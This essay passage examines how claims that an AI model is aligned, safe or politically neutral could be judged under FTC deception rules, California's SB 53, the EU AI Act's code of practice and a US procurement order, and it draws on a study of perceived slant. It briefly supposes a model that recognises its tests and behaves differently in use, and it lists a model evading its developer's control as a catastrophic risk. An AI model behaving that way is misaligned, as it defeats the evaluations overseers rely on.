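If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Its examples of such groups include children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. It would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The same words can therefore be deceptive on a waiting-room poster but acceptable in a medical journal.

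This resembles the rule on which the listener's default supplies the missing evaluator, but a contextualist usually looks for the one evaluator that completes the sentence, while the FTC doesn't have to settle on one meaning. If a claim has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if the seller meant something else. The FTC does presume that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, but that doesn't excuse the seller from other reasonable interpretations.

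Suppose some patients take "M is aligned" to mean that other patients liked M's answers, and others take it to mean that the answers are medically sound. Both readings seem reasonable on a website for health advice. The first is true, since M has 84% approval from users. If the doctors were right to reject 39% of the answers, the second is false, and the company could be liable for it. The 39% figure alone wouldn't prove the second reading false, because the doctors may have rejected some sound answers for being badly worded, so the FTC would want to know what was wrong with the answers.

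Calling the claim an opinion might not protect the company. The FTC generally doesn't act against correctly stated opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. It can act if the company doesn't honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents its basis, or if consumers reasonably infer a fact from it. "In our view, M is aligned" could still imply that someone qualified had checked M's advice about doses.

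The FTC also rarely brings cases over subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. An advertiser can call a chocolate bar delicious even though some people dislike chocolate. Nobody expects the seller to have measured deliciousness, and a buyer can easily check by taking a bite. A patient can't test advice about a dose that way. Philosophers often illustrate relative truth with matters of taste, where misleading people does little harm. This may make the relativist defence of a safety claim look stronger than it is.

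### True and still misleading

One remedy is for the company to name its evaluator, replacing "M is aligned" with "84% of M's answers were acceptable to users". That sentence is true for Ada, Ben and anybody else who checks the count. It can still give patients a false belief if the company knows the doctors' figure and leaves it out, because patients may assume that a medical product wouldn't advertise approval by users if doctors had rejected many of the answers.

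The FTC considers an omission misleading if the missing information is needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people. Companies don't have to disclose everything useful. The FTC once rejected a proposed rule on nutrition disclosures because the need to disclose depends on what an advertisement has claimed. If the company advertised only M's friendly tone, it probably wouldn't need to disclose the doctors' verdict, but leaving it out would be hard to justify if the company suggested that patients can rely on M's advice.

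| What the company tells patients | Is it true? | Could it mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| "M is aligned." | True for the users | Yes, if patients take it to mean medically sound |
| "84% of M's answers were acceptable to users." | Yes | Yes, if patients take it as evidence that doctors would approve |
| "84% were acceptable to users and 61% to doctors." | Yes | Much less, though patients may not know why the doctors objected |
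| "Users enjoy talking to M." | Yes, if they do | Probably not |

Where the information appears also matters. According to the FTC, accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline, and fine print may not be enough either. So the company couldn't safely print "ALIGNED" at the top of the page and define it in a footnote as "acceptable to 75% of users". Anthropic puts its warning about Mythos Preview's greater risk in the same paragraph as the claim that it is the best-aligned. A newspaper that repeated the claim without the warning would give readers a much more favorable impression than Anthropic did.

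A company can also mislead people by choosing its evaluator after seeing the results. Suppose the true approval rate for a model is 70% in every group, below the pass mark of 75%. If a company asks one panel to judge 100 independent answers, the model has about a 16% chance of reaching 75 by luck. If the company asks 20 separate panels, each judging a fresh set of answers, the chance that at least one of them passes the model is:

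1 − (1 − 0.163)²⁰ ≈ 0.97

The company can then announce that the model passed with, say, rural pharmacists. The relativized claim about that test is true, because the company names the evaluator and reports the count correctly. But readers will assume that the company chose rural pharmacists for some reason other than the result. To judge the figure, they also need to know how many panels the company tried and when it chose this one. Großmann's advice to fix the target in advance would prevent this trick, provided the company also published the results for every panel it consulted.

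### Two laws about frontier models

The FTC's test covers advertising of every kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies more specifically to companies that train the largest AI models. It forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and they may not make such statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by one of these larger developers.

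SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. "Foreseeable" and "material" leave room for judgment, but the definition doesn't refer to anyone's approval, so a developer couldn't defend a false statement about such a risk by saying that its raters were satisfied.

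An exception covers statements that a developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer, relying on its own tests, says that the risk from a model is low, and the model later helps somebody attack a power grid. The exception may still apply if the tests were sound by the standards of the time. If the staff had known that the model recognised most of the tests and behaved differently in use, their belief might still be sincere but would be hard to call reasonable.

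The exception therefore distinguishes being wrong from being to blame, as MacFarlane does with Uncle Jack's visit, but explaining this distinction doesn't require relative truth. The developer's evidence affects whether the developer acted responsibly, not how dangerous the model was.

SB 53 also holds large developers to their own standards. Each one writes a framework, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and must then follow it. The claim in dispute is then "we met our own standard", which the attorney general can test against the company's records. SB 53 doesn't cover most everyday claims about alignment, however. Ada's remark about a health chatbot would normally fall under consumer law, since it has nothing to do with catastrophes on that scale.

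The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties, including with fines.

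Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security must set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. They must justify these criteria and allow a safety margin for errors in their tests and for changes after release. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must take further measures before it goes ahead, which may mean restricting the model or not releasing it.

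The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test a model, in addition to the company's own staff. Exceptions include cases where the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or where the company looked early enough for suitable evaluators and found none. This divides up work that Ada's company did alone. The company proposes the acceptance criteria, outsiders help gather the evidence, and the Commission's AI Office can question both. A company could still choose a very generous criterion and meet it easily, so a lot depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject bad justifications.

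### Neutral for whom?

People can count the deaths a technology causes, even if they disagree about how many are acceptable. Comparable facts about political neutrality are much harder to find. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. These are truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and ideological neutrality, which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

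The order forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Under that wording, much depends on the developer's intent. The budget office also wants vendors to give users a way to report answers that violate the principles, so users' perceptions matter too. Neither document names a group whose judgment decides whether an answer is neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", a description that many supporters of those policies would itself call partisan.

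Political scientists have tried to measure neutrality by asking the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 language models made by eight companies. They had 10,007 Americans each compare 18 pairs of answers and judge their political slant.

People saw nearly all the models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, they perceived a left slant in almost every model's answers, and they saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw a left slant in models from seven of the eight companies. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence, people found them less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

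The most persuasive finding in the study is that Democrats mostly perceived the same slant as Republicans, even though these are the two groups that disagree most about American politics. If only Republicans had perceived it, a developer could have blamed their politics. But the study measured how answers look to Americans. People in a country with a different political centre might see the same answer about public health care as moderate, or even conservative.

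An answer's average rating across parties can also be neutral when neither party rates it neutral. Suppose people rate an answer from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). Republicans give it −0.4 and Democrats −0.1, so with equal weights the average is −0.25. The developer rewrites the answer, and both ratings rise by 0.25. The average is now zero, but Republicans rate the answer −0.15 and Democrats +0.15, so each party thinks it leans towards the other. The answer would meet a contract that required an average of zero, but not one that required a rating of zero from each party.

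Perceived neutrality can conflict with accuracy too. If many people see a correct answer about climate change as left-leaning, a developer might make it look more neutral by expressing doubts that the evidence doesn't support. The model would then do worse on the first principle and, if neutrality means perceived neutrality, better on the second. Graders may also disagree about hedging. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that users saw more ambivalent answers as more neutral, but Anthropic, in its audit of Mythos Preview, counted overly hedged answers on political topics as a fault, which it called evasiveness.

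A vendor that tells an agency "our model is neutral for our evaluators" therefore hasn't shown that it has met the contract. But if the contract doesn't say who judges, a rival couldn't show much more. An agency could fix this by naming the groups of raters, the questions and the largest slant it will accept in any group's ratings, and by exempting answers that are plainly correct. Vendors would then know what they had to do, and an auditor could check whether they had done it. Voters who thought the agency had chosen the wrong raters could still take that political objection to the agency instead of the vendor.
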